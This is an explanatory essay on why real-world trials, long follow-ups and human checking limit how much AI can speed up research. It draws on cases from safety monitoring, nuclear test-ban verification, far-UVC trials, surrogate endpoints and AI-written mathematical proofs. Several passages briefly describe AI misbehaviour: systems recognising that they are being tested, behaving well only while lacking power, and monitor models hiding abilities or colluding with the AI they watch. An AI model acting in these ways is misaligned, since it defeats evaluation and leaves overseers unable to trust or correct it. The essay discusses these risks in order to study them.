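| 250 copies for 12 months | 28% | 1 in 500 a month |
| 100 copies for 30 months | 4% | 1 in 800 a month |

All three tests support the same 1 in 1,000 bound if every month of every copy is independent. If not, the month-long test is by far the weakest.

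Simulation can show how the agent behaves in situations that somebody has thought of. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, imagines AI agents building and improving a million complex test scenarios around the clock. But in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* he also says that the biggest obstacle to building good monitors, which watch another AI for harmful actions, is a shortage of varied test environments that closely resemble real use. Only real use shows which situations come up and how often. Once a company has recorded these situations, it can replay them repeatedly in simulation.

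More simulated months also help little if the AI recognises that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, describes this as a major practical challenge for safety testing. It also calls for benchmarks that close the gap between how reliable AI agents look in tests and how reliable they are in use.

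Even years of good behaviour in low-stakes field use would not show whether an AI behaves well only while it lacks the power to do otherwise. The direct test would be to give it that power and watch, which nobody can do safely.

### Safety practice inside companies

Hobbhahn expects powerful AI to speed up thinking of every kind, but he lists three sorts of safety work that may see very little of the benefit:

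- Physical work. A single improvement to hardware or physical security might take months or years.
- Norms and behaviour. Changing an organisation's culture typically takes months or years, and AI companies may need to move from the habits of a start-up to something closer to those of a military.
- Company politics. A safety method that needs a large training run has to compete for computing power when everyone else in the company wants it too.

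These durations are his judgement, and he gives no data for them. They matter because he thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine whether AI turns out well or badly. If that period lasted three months, a culture change that takes a year would not be finished in time if it started only when the period began.

A laboratory test of a monitor for a company's AI agents can show how many harmful actions the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm, but it can't show how staff will respond to those alarms. Suppose the monitor checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would get 1,000 false alarms a day, and at five minutes each, these would occupy more than ten people full-time. Staff might hire ten people, raise the threshold for an alarm, or stop checking the alarms.

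A company could learn some of this quickly by mixing fake alarms in with real ones and timing the response. But a drill run now shows only how people react while the monitor is new. It takes two years to find out whether they still react in the second year, on the evening before a big launch.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so researchers also cannot randomly assign hundreds of companies to different safety cultures. One company could still introduce a new practice team by team, in random order, as hospitals can with an AI tool, but the teams would talk to one another, making the practice's effect harder to measure.

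AI can do much of the preparation. Hobbhahn recommends building automated safety tests before a new model arrives, so that the company can run them on the first day. For a model that will monitor other AIs, the tests would check whether it is hiding its abilities and whether it would collude with the AI it watches. If a company does this for several releases in a row, its staff also get used to waiting for the results before they use the model.

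AI could design a more physically secure data centre in days and simulate attacks on the design. A team of mock intruders can test the real building in a week, but only once it has been built and guards are working there.

### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Neither outside audits nor embedded evaluators have much of a record yet. An outside audit checks a company's safety claims at particular times, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company with continuing access to its models, records and staff. METR's assessment of how fast research is moving at Anthropic is one of the first outside checks to draw on extensive private data from an AI company. Embedded evaluators are even newer. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, when Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

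Evaluators' technical skill is fairly quick to test. A company could train a model with a hidden flaw, or remove some entries from a log, and see whether evaluators who don't know what to look for find the problem. If they found all 30 planted problems, the rule of three would put their miss rate for problems of that kind below about 10%. AI could produce many such problems cheaply.

Somebody in the company wants evaluators to find the planted problems. In real use, the company may have reasons to withhold the most damaging evidence, or it may show evaluators important evidence and then redact it from their published report, as Anthropic did with METR. Evaluators also rely on the company for access, and may soften their criticism over time to keep it.

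The hardest thing to test beforehand is what happens when an evaluator objects to a launch worth billions of dollars. Such disputes may be rare. If each of five companies had two serious ones a year, it would take three years to observe 30. Those 30 would not be fully independent, because each company would watch how the others handled theirs.

If the evaluators raise no objections for a year, the company may have had no serious problems, or the evaluators may have seen too little. A better measure is to wait until problems come to light and calculate what share of them the evaluators had already reported, but some problems may take years to surface.

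### Verifying an agreement between countries

Countries that agree to limit something dangerous want to know whether the others are complying. The history of the nuclear test ban shows that a system for checking compliance can take a long time to build, with much of that time spent on things other than testing the system.

Seismometers can record the waves from an underground nuclear explosion far away, but earthquakes produce similar waves. In 1958 experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 land stations, backed by inspections, could monitor a ban on nuclear explosions down to about five kilotons. For underground explosions they relied heavily on one American test, Rainier, from the year before. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected from Rainier, so small explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes than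 the experts had thought.

Theorists then calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity. To measure the effect, the United States exploded a device of about five kilotons in a Mississippi salt dome in 1964, and in 1966 set off a much smaller one in the cavity left by the first. The cavity weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, a figure that researchers could establish only with an explosion in real rock.

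The treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. In 1976 a Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva began to design an international seismic network, which countries then tried out three times:

- In 1984, 37 countries spent two months exchanging summary measurements, such as the times at which waves arrived.
- In 1991, 34 countries spent six weeks exchanging full recordings as well, with four data centres processing them.
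- From January 1995, a full-scale trial ran continuously, with one international data centre.

The 1991 trial led the experts to redesign the system around a single centre and a core set of stations that sent it data continuously. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in September 1996 but has still not entered into force. The last trial grew into the treaty's monitoring network. The network was only partly built in October 2006, when its seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test, an explosion of less than a kiloton.

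Researchers can measure a seismometer's sensitivity in a laboratory and use old recordings to test whether software locates events correctly. They needed the trials to find out whether stations in dozens of countries would keep running and send their data on time in a form the centre could use. The trials also gave officials and scientists from rival countries years of practice in working together.

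The twenty years from 1976 to 1996 were not a fixed wait. The first two trials collected data for about three and a half months in total, and formal negotiations on the treaty began only in 1994. AI could have shortened the design work and the analysis between trials, but it is much less clear that AI could have brought forward the end of the Cold War.

The seismologists could also practise on real earthquakes, since thousands strong enough to test such a network occur every year. Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on the size of AI training runs would have no similar natural events to practise on. Countries would have to stage violations, with one side hiding a training run in a working data centre and the other side's inspectors trying to find it.

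Engineers could settle part of this beforehand, such as whether a meter attached to a chip survives tampering. Countries would need a joint exercise to learn how often ordinary work looks like a violation, whether guards let the inspectors in, and what a government does when inspectors accuse it wrongly. They could run the first exercises before they agree on any limits, as the seismologists did.

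### Ultraviolet light against infections

AI may make it easier for people to deliberately cause a pandemic, so some biosecurity researchers want defences that work against any germ that spreads through the air. One candidate is far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, usually at 222 nanometres. According to *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, far-UVC inactivates a wide variety of pathogens but hardly penetrates the living cells of the skin and eyes. Lamps can therefore stay on while people are in the room.

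The laboratory evidence is strong. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, the registry entry for a Canadian trial, cites early findings that a permitted dose inactivated 90% of airborne human coronaviruses in 8 minutes and almost all of them in 25. Fewer live viruses in the air need not mean equally few infections, because people also catch infections elsewhere. Roughly:

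reduction in infections = share caught in lit rooms × share of those that the lamps prevent

The number of infections that lamps can prevent in a care home depends on where residents catch them, which no laboratory can measure. If residents catch a quarter of their infections in the dining room and corridors, lamps that stopped all transmission there would prevent about a quarter. Residents in the Canadian trial spend three to four hours a day in the rooms with lamps.

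Several trials in care homes have directly measured whether ultraviolet light reduces infections. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues tested an older kind of ultraviolet appliance, which disinfects air as it passes through, in four Australian homes. They divided each home into two zones, switched the appliances on in one zone for six weeks, then swapped. After seven cycles over 110 weeks, the zones with active appliances had 9% fewer respiratory infections, but the data were also consistent with anything from a 23% reduction to a 9% increase. A later, unplanned analysis found a statistically significant reduction of about 12%.

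The trial was designed to detect a halving of infections. By the formula for how many events a drug trial needs, detecting a 9% reduction would take about 4,700 infections, and this trial counted 475 in the periods it compared. Reaching 4,700 would take about 21 years with four homes. With forty homes it would take about two years, or somewhat longer in practice, because infections come in outbreaks and are not independent.

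Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, tested far-UVC in Denmark for six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms, and ten carried on as usual. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections that needed hospital treatment. The home with more lamps had 31% fewer, but that estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with a doubling.

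More light should not reduce the benefit, so something other than the lamps probably explains part of the difference. Each group had only one home, so almost any other difference between the homes could be responsible. For example, the more successful home cleaned its common rooms daily, and the other cleaned them weekly. The researchers, who list the lamps' manufacturer among their affiliations, call the results preliminary until a randomised trial confirms them. They also found a few lamps unplugged, a problem that does not arise in sealed-chamber tests.

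Better trials take longer. A Canadian trial randomly assigned groups of residents in three homes to far-UVC or dummy lamps for two to three flu seasons. Its team began planning in 2020 (Research Nova Scotia, 2023). The registry now lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of conventional ultraviolet lamps in 12 homes in France. All 848 devices are switched on, but some contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents know which homes have the real treatment. The homes swap treatments after the first winter. The trial needs two winters and the summer between them, which takes 19 months however quickly anyone analyses the data.

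Using twice as many homes for a single winter would save a year, but the researchers could no longer compare each home with itself, and they would depend on that winter being typical. They could also run half the trial in the southern hemisphere, where winter comes during the northern summer.

AI could shorten the work that follows a trial. The Australian trial ended in November 2023, and its results came out 20 months later, in July 2025. That was 47 months after the trial began. Publishing on its last day would have cut the total to 27 months.

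Field trials can also save years of wasted effort. CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports on a British trial that compared 48 homes given air filters with 47 others between 2021 and 2024. The trial found no evidence that the filters reduced winter respiratory infections. Filters reliably remove particles from the air, so a government that looked only at laboratory results might have bought them for every nursing home in the country.

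Long-term safety is a separate question that takes longer to answer. Sugihara, Kaidzu and colleagues (2024), in *Ocular safety of 222‐nm far‐ultraviolet‐c full‐room germicidal irradiation*, examined the eyes of doctors who worked under far-UVC lamps in a Japanese clinic and found no damage after 36 months. But only four of the original six doctors were still working in the room by then, and they spent an average of about five to seven hours a week there.

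Three years without harm in four people is weak evidence about everyone else. The rule of three is inaccurate for so small a group, but an exact calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 53% on the share of people harmed. The doctors' exposure also stayed within an older limit of 22 millijoules per square centimetre a day, which the American body that sets it has since raised to 160. The study provides little evidence about people who might spend forty hours a week under brighter lamps for decades.

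Buildings can also change the hazard. The lamps may produce ozone, and Kristensen and colleagues expanded their ozone measurements during the trial because most existing evidence came from small, unoccupied spaces.

Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) describes a research plan by Blueprint Biosecurity, which works to prevent pandemics. The plan starts with research on the doses needed in real rooms and the light's biological and chemical effects, then moves to randomised trials in buildings. Laboratories can do much of the early work, and AI can speed it up. But researchers can't examine the eyes of people who have spent ten years under the lamps until at least ten years after the lamps are installed.

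## Can proxies, simulated people or faster designs replace the wait?

A study needs a two-year follow-up only if researchers can't work out the two-year result sooner. In medicine they often can, which is why doctors measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. If a similar early measure worked for chatbots, the chatbot study might not need its full wait.

Very fast AI would cut the 57-month project only to 24.6 months, because the project includes a two-year wait. If four months of data predicted the two-year result, the project would take 4.6 months. To find such predictors, AI could search thousands of early measurements for those that correlate with later outcomes. Researchers could also use AI systems in place of the participants, or choose a study design with less waiting.

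### Predicting late results from early ones

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome. One measurement rarely captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction. In the chatbot study, their method would work like this:

1. Researchers randomly give some people the chatbot, then measure everyone's loneliness and time with friends after three months.
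2. They find older data on other people whom somebody has already followed for two years. These people need not have used a chatbot.
3. From the older data, they work out a formula that predicts loneliness at two years from the three-month measurements.
4. They apply the formula to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for the two groups.

The prediction for each person is the surrogate index. In the simplest version:

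predicted long-term effect = sum of (effect on each early measure × its weight in the older data)

Suppose that in the older data each extra point of loneliness at three months goes with 0.6 extra points at two years, and each weekly hour lost with friends goes with another 0.2. If the chatbot raises loneliness by one point at three months and reduces time with friends by two hours a week, the predicted effect at two years is 0.6 + 0.4, or one point.

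The main assumption, called surrogacy, is that the early measures capture the whole effect of the treatment. Once researchers know someone's loneliness and time with friends at three months, knowing whether that person had the chatbot should not improve the prediction. The assumption fails if the chatbot slowly makes people worse at handling disagreements, and they lose friends as a result only in the second year. Another assumption, called comparability, is that early and late measurements are related in the same way in the experiment as in the older data.

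Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California in the late 1980s. Researchers had nine years of records on 4,405 people in Riverside's programme group and 1,040 in its comparison group. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them from its early ones, using data on 13,725 people in three other places to derive the formula. The table shows the programme's effect on the employment rate, averaged over the nine years, in percentage points.

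| Data used | Surrogate index | Assuming the early effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 quarters | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 quarters | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 quarters | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| Measured over all 36 quarters | 6.4 | 6.4 |

A year and a half of data predicted the nine-year result to within about 5%. The same data gave an effect on earnings of $239 a quarter, compared with a measured $249. The benefit faded over time, so the employment estimate nearly doubled when the early effect was assumed to last.

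The test was slightly easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes the six quarters the researchers had already seen. Without those quarters, the prediction is about 5.0 points and the true figure is about 5.3, which is still close.

A bigger problem is knowing when to stop collecting data. After one quarter, the effect estimated from the index was about a sixth of its true size. Athey and colleagues had nine years of records, so they could check that surrogacy roughly held after six quarters. Comparability did not hold, although the error this caused was evidently small here. Someone evaluating a new programme cannot run these checks, because the late outcomes do not exist yet. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

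The method can underestimate or overestimate long-term effects. Across nine long trials in development economics, it underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. This error is small, but some of chatbots' effects on well-being may be no larger. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how overestimates arise. Sociable people see more of their friends both now and later, so the older data exaggerate how much a change in someone's social life this month will affect it in two years.

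### What online platforms have learned

Companies that run websites and apps run thousands of short experiments a year but care about results months later, so they have more practice with this problem than almost anyone else. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

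In the worrying exceptions, the early result was the opposite of the later one. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and exceeded the comparison group's by three months.

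In both cases people responded quickly to something that put them off later. Companion chatbots could have the same effect, so the high rate of agreement at Netflix is not very reassuring about them. Two months is also a short time to treat as the long run, and the experts said that simple early measures can do badly when a product is new or changes radically. The platforms were mostly predicting whether people would come back, which they can count automatically, but a person who comes back every day may be either happy or dependent.

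### Heartbeats and bones

A surrogate can make biological sense and still lead doctors to harm their patients. After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing these would prevent sudden deaths. The trial described in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress and randomly assigned them to take the drug or a placebo.

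The drugs encainide and flecainide had the intended effect on patients' heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). The drugs would have looked successful in a study that measured only heartbeats.

Bone density is a better surrogate. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) agreed that companies testing osteoporosis drugs could measure hip bone density instead of waiting for participants to break bones. The evidence came from SABRE, a project that pooled 52 randomised trials with more than 160,000 participants, according to UCSF. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* reports that differences in how much the drugs raised hip density explained 73% of the variation in how well they prevented hip fractures.

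It took 12 years to get this shortcut approved, even though doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and the project needed no new trials. According to IFP's *Proxy Praxis*, collecting and analysing the data took from 2013 to 2018, largely because the records were scattered among companies and each transfer needed a legal agreement. Approval took another seven years. AI could have done the analysis quickly, but the companies would still have had to hand over the data. IFP thinks validating a newly discovered marker could take several decades under the current system, because researchers would have to generate the data first.

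The approved measure is the change in bone density after 24 months, so the wait is still two years. Using it reduces the number of participants more than it shortens the trial. IFP cites estimates of 500 to 1,000 participants, instead of the 10,000 or more in a fracture trial.

Even bone density does not predict fractures for every drug. In a four-year trial of 202 women, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues found that fluoride made the spine much denser without reducing spinal fractures, and that other fractures increased (*Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*). Fluoride changes the chemistry of bone, making it denser but more brittle. Most other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break down and rebuild bone, and for those drugs higher density goes with fewer fractures. The approval also applies to the average result of a trial in a specified group of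 patients, and *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (2026) points out that it does not let a doctor predict whether one patient will break a hip.

Regulators accept many surrogate markers on weaker evidence than this. Emory University reports that 22 of 37 markers on the FDA's list for chronic diseases had no published meta-analysis (a study combining results from many trials) linking them to any outcome patients would notice.

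### Asking a language model to be the participant

A simulated participant is a language model that answers as if it were a particular person. The researcher describes someone's age, job and opinions, sometimes adding an interview or hundreds of the person's earlier answers, then asks the model how this person would respond to a new question. A simulation of a specific real person is called a digital twin. To simulate an experiment, researchers show different versions of a text to different simulated people and compare the answers. Thousands of simulated participants can finish in an afternoon.

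AI models have predicted some survey results well. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a standard social survey about 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. That year Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. A team choosing among fifty wordings of a health message could reasonably use such a model to pick five for a real trial.

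Later tests compared each digital twin with the person it was modeled on. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 pre-registered studies using twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between the answers of people and their twins was only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

A model can get a high accuracy score even when its answers vary too little. These studies measure accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. Suppose half of a group answers 3 on a seven-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone is wrong about every person, but its average error is 1 on a range of 6, so it scores 83%. Adding more detail about each person does not seem to solve the problem, according to the full title of *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026).

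*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) asks how many real participants the twins could replace. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between twins and people after subtracting the average for each version of the experiment:

largest possible reduction in variance = ρ²

Variance here measures how uncertain the result is, and the number of participants a study needs is proportional to it. At a ρ of 0.1, twins could therefore replace at most 10 people in a study of 1,000. The median ρ in 12 comparisons was 0.028, at which twins would replace less than one person in a study of that size.

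Twins sometimes got the average effect right anyway. In a test of framing, where the wording of the options changes people's choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins. But for anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it, the effect was 0.93 in people and only 0.12 in twins. In a third test the twins' effect went in the wrong direction. A researcher with only the twins' results could not have known which to believe.

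Framing and anchoring are also famous effects that textbooks have described for decades, so a model's training data may include descriptions of them. No textbook describes living for two years with an AI companion that remembers every conversation. Researchers can ask a simulated person how lonely they feel after those two years, but the simulated person has not lived through them, so the answer is a guess. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that records of the past cannot reliably predict behaviour under new conditions without further assumptions. They recommend using simulations and digital twins to filter ideas before real experiments.

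The case for simulation is stronger if people respond to new AI much as they responded to earlier things. Loneliness, flattery and habit are all older than chatbots, so a model's training data may contain a good deal about them. Researchers could test this by having a model predict the results of a trial of a product released after its training data ended, and sealing the predictions until the trial ends. The four-week British trial of warm and cold chatbots would make a good first test, in which a model would have to predict that people's preference for the warm versions shrinks while attachment grows. Success would still be little evidence that a model could predict effects over two years.

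### Designs that save time

Other shortcuts keep real people and change how researchers study them. Each design saves time at a different stage.

| Design | How it works | What it shortens | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform trial | One standing trial tests many treatments | Start-up and enrolment | Follow-up for each treatment |
| Adaptive trial | Researchers change or stop the trial as results arrive | Enrolment, and follow-up if a large effect appears early | Late effects |
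| Challenge trial | Researchers deliberately expose volunteers | Waiting for events | Slow effects |
| Natural experiment | An outside event decides who is exposed | Start-up and enrolment | Follow-up, unless the event is old |
| Existing records | Researchers use measurements that somebody already took | Follow-up, if the exposure is old | Anything new |

A platform trial needs fewer participants and less time than separate trials, because its treatments share a comparison group. Testing three treatments in separate trials with 500 people in each group takes 3,000 participants, while a platform trial takes 2,000. Britain's RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and announced in June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among the sickest patients. It could produce results that quickly because its main outcome was death within 28 days.

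Adaptive trials can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The heartbeat trial stopped testing encainide and flecainide when the extra deaths became clear, which saved lives. But the average time saved is modest, at 86 days in the Tufts figures, and Teslo warns that stopping early for a very large benefit is not a general solution to long development times.

Challenge trials help most when events are rare. If half of the volunteers deliberately exposed to a virus catch it, researchers need only a few dozen people and a few weeks. But preparing the trial can cancel out the time saved. Britain's COVID-19 challenge study infected its first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the first vaccines were in use. A hospital could similarly test doctors on recorded cases with planted AI errors instead of waiting for real ones. This would show how well doctors catch mistakes now, but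 not how well they will after five more years of relying on the AI.

Natural experiments sometimes let researchers use data from the past instead of collecting it anew. Facebook reached American colleges one after another from 2004, while many of the colleges were already surveying their students' mental health. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin later compared colleges that had Facebook with those still waiting for it, without having to enrol anyone, and found that its arrival made students' mental health worse. But they did not publish until 2022, and since nearly every college had Facebook within about two and a half years, the comparison could not reveal effects that took longer than that to appear.

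Few natural experiments in AI use last long enough. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, but only for about a month, and people could get around the block. OpenAI's logs of ChatGPT use go back to late 2022, but they don't include a measure of loneliness, and health records don't show who talks to a chatbot. Linking the two would require people's consent.

### Who has run the long study?

SABRE could validate bone density as a surrogate because drug companies had already spent decades counting fractures. Athey and colleagues needed nine years of records to show that six quarters were enough. The platform experts also concluded that nobody can validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments.

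No data link early measures to later outcomes for companion chatbots, since the randomised trials lasted only about a month, or for students who learn with AI. Schools do have long records that link early marks to later results, but these come from pupils who did their own work. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, an ordinary chatbot improved practice scores but lowered exam scores, so an index that used practice scores to predict learning would have wrongly indicated a benefit.

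The first long trial could therefore make later ones shorter. Suppose researchers start a two-year chatbot trial in January 2027 and measure people after one, three and six months as well as at the end. In January 2029 they would learn the two-year result and which of the early measurements had predicted it. If the three-month measurements had, researchers could judge a similar chatbot released in 2029 within about three months.

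One trial is enough to check a shortcut, but building a shortcut takes more. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning a surrogate index from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures, so an index with five measures needs at least five. With enough money, these experiments can run at the same time and still take two years. They should also include products with large effects, good or bad. Platforms tend to end such experiments early, so they have little evidence on how well their surrogates work when the stakes are highest.

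A validated shortcut can also stop working. The workshop participants found that surrogates generally perform well only for experiments of the same kind, and that people can game them. A company that knows regulators measure loneliness after three months could design a chatbot that does no harm until after then. Like fluoride, a new AI system might affect people in a way that the old measurements miss. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results. For AI products, such a library would need new long trials whenever the products changed in important ways, and each trial would take as long as the first.

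## How fast can people check and understand what AI research produces?

A faster study saves little time if its result then waits for someone to check it. Suppose AI produces 1,000 results a month and people can check 100. The backlog grows by 900 a month and reaches 10,800 after a year:

backlog = (results per month − checks per month) × months

At 100 checks a month, people would need nine years to clear it, even if the AI produced nothing more.

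One way to prevent a backlog is to check results faster. Doubling the number of checkers would help little, because the backlog after a year would still be 9,600 results. To keep up, people would have to check ten times as many results, and someone who spends a tenth as long on each will miss more errors unless better tools compensate for the lost time.

People could also check only a random sample of the results. If they check 100 of the 1,000 and find no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%. There could still be about 30 wrong results a month, and nobody would know which ones. A sample like this can show whether an AI is generally reliable, but it helps little with a decision that depends on one particular result.

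Or people can let AI do the checking, which clears the queue but makes them depend on the checker. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 results are wrong and an AI checker misses a tenth of the errors, so five get through each month. A second checker that also missed a tenth, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, would reduce this to about one every two months, while a second copy of the same model would probably miss the same five.

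How long checking takes also depends on what people need to know. In the chatbot study, someone has to confirm that the data and statistics support the reported rise in loneliness. Understanding why people became lonelier is a separate task, since the chatbot may have replaced their friends or made people less patient with their friends. A regulator then has to work out what the finding implies for a rule, such as whether the finding also applies to children or to next year's model.

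### What mathematicians have confirmed

Mathematics should be the easiest field to check, because a computer can verify a proof step by step once someone has written it in a formal language. Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely produced by an unreleased AI model, that cover 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Experts typically take months or years to review a major result.

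OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on that paper. OpenAI also revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but that share includes only those in which someone had already found problems.

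Seven weeks later, nobody appears to have published a count of how many results independent mathematicians have confirmed. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and none of the three withdrawn papers did. But AI-written Lean code needs further tests to show that it proves the intended theorem, and by 12 November nobody had run those tests systematically on the release. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He is most concerned about the results that have no formal proof, which make up more than half, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

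Understanding the results is taking longer. One of the manuscripts claims a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), the number theorist Dongryul Kim said the manuscript had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, but he did not know whether anyone understood it. Nobody had finished checking the proof either, although it was already influencing other research.

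Poor writing is one reason AI research can be slow to check and understand. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who could not make sense of a solution in OpenAI's release to one of his favourite problems. A journal editor can reject such a paper, but a mathematician who needs the result has to work through it or wait for someone else to explain it.

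OpenAI handled a later result differently. It says its model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of particle physics, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before it is released. Waiting could save others from studying a faulty proof, but it leaves the checking to a very small group.

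### What a machine-checked proof settles

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, on four grounds:

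- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own computers.
- The code proves that exact statement and not an easier one, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several independent checkers accept every step of the proof.

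Two of these checkers took about 28 minutes and about 3 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

The first of the four grounds still depends on human judgement. If the formal version of a theorem accidentally includes a condition that no number can meet, a computer will accept the proof even though the theorem applies to nothing. Experts had already settled the wording of the Riemann hypothesis, but many new results need new definitions, and someone has to read those.

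Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. He admits he presented the complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. But people can grasp the main ideas without reading every page. By 22 November the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had published a draft explanation, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

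Official recognition has its own fixed wait. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, but will consider awarding it only after a qualifying outlet has published the proof, mathematicians have generally accepted it, and at least two years have passed since publication. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* describes these rules. Faster checking cannot shorten the two years, which give people time to find mistakes and absorb the ideas.

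A formal proof also does not show that the paper it accompanies is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof, so the Lean check did not verify the written argument.

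They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint. One bound stated in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function (its successive rates of change), but the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians who study the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that no machine has checked.

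Bastounis and colleagues also show that no algorithm can translate every piece of written mathematics into Lean faithfully. This result is about the hardest cases, so AI might still translate most papers well.

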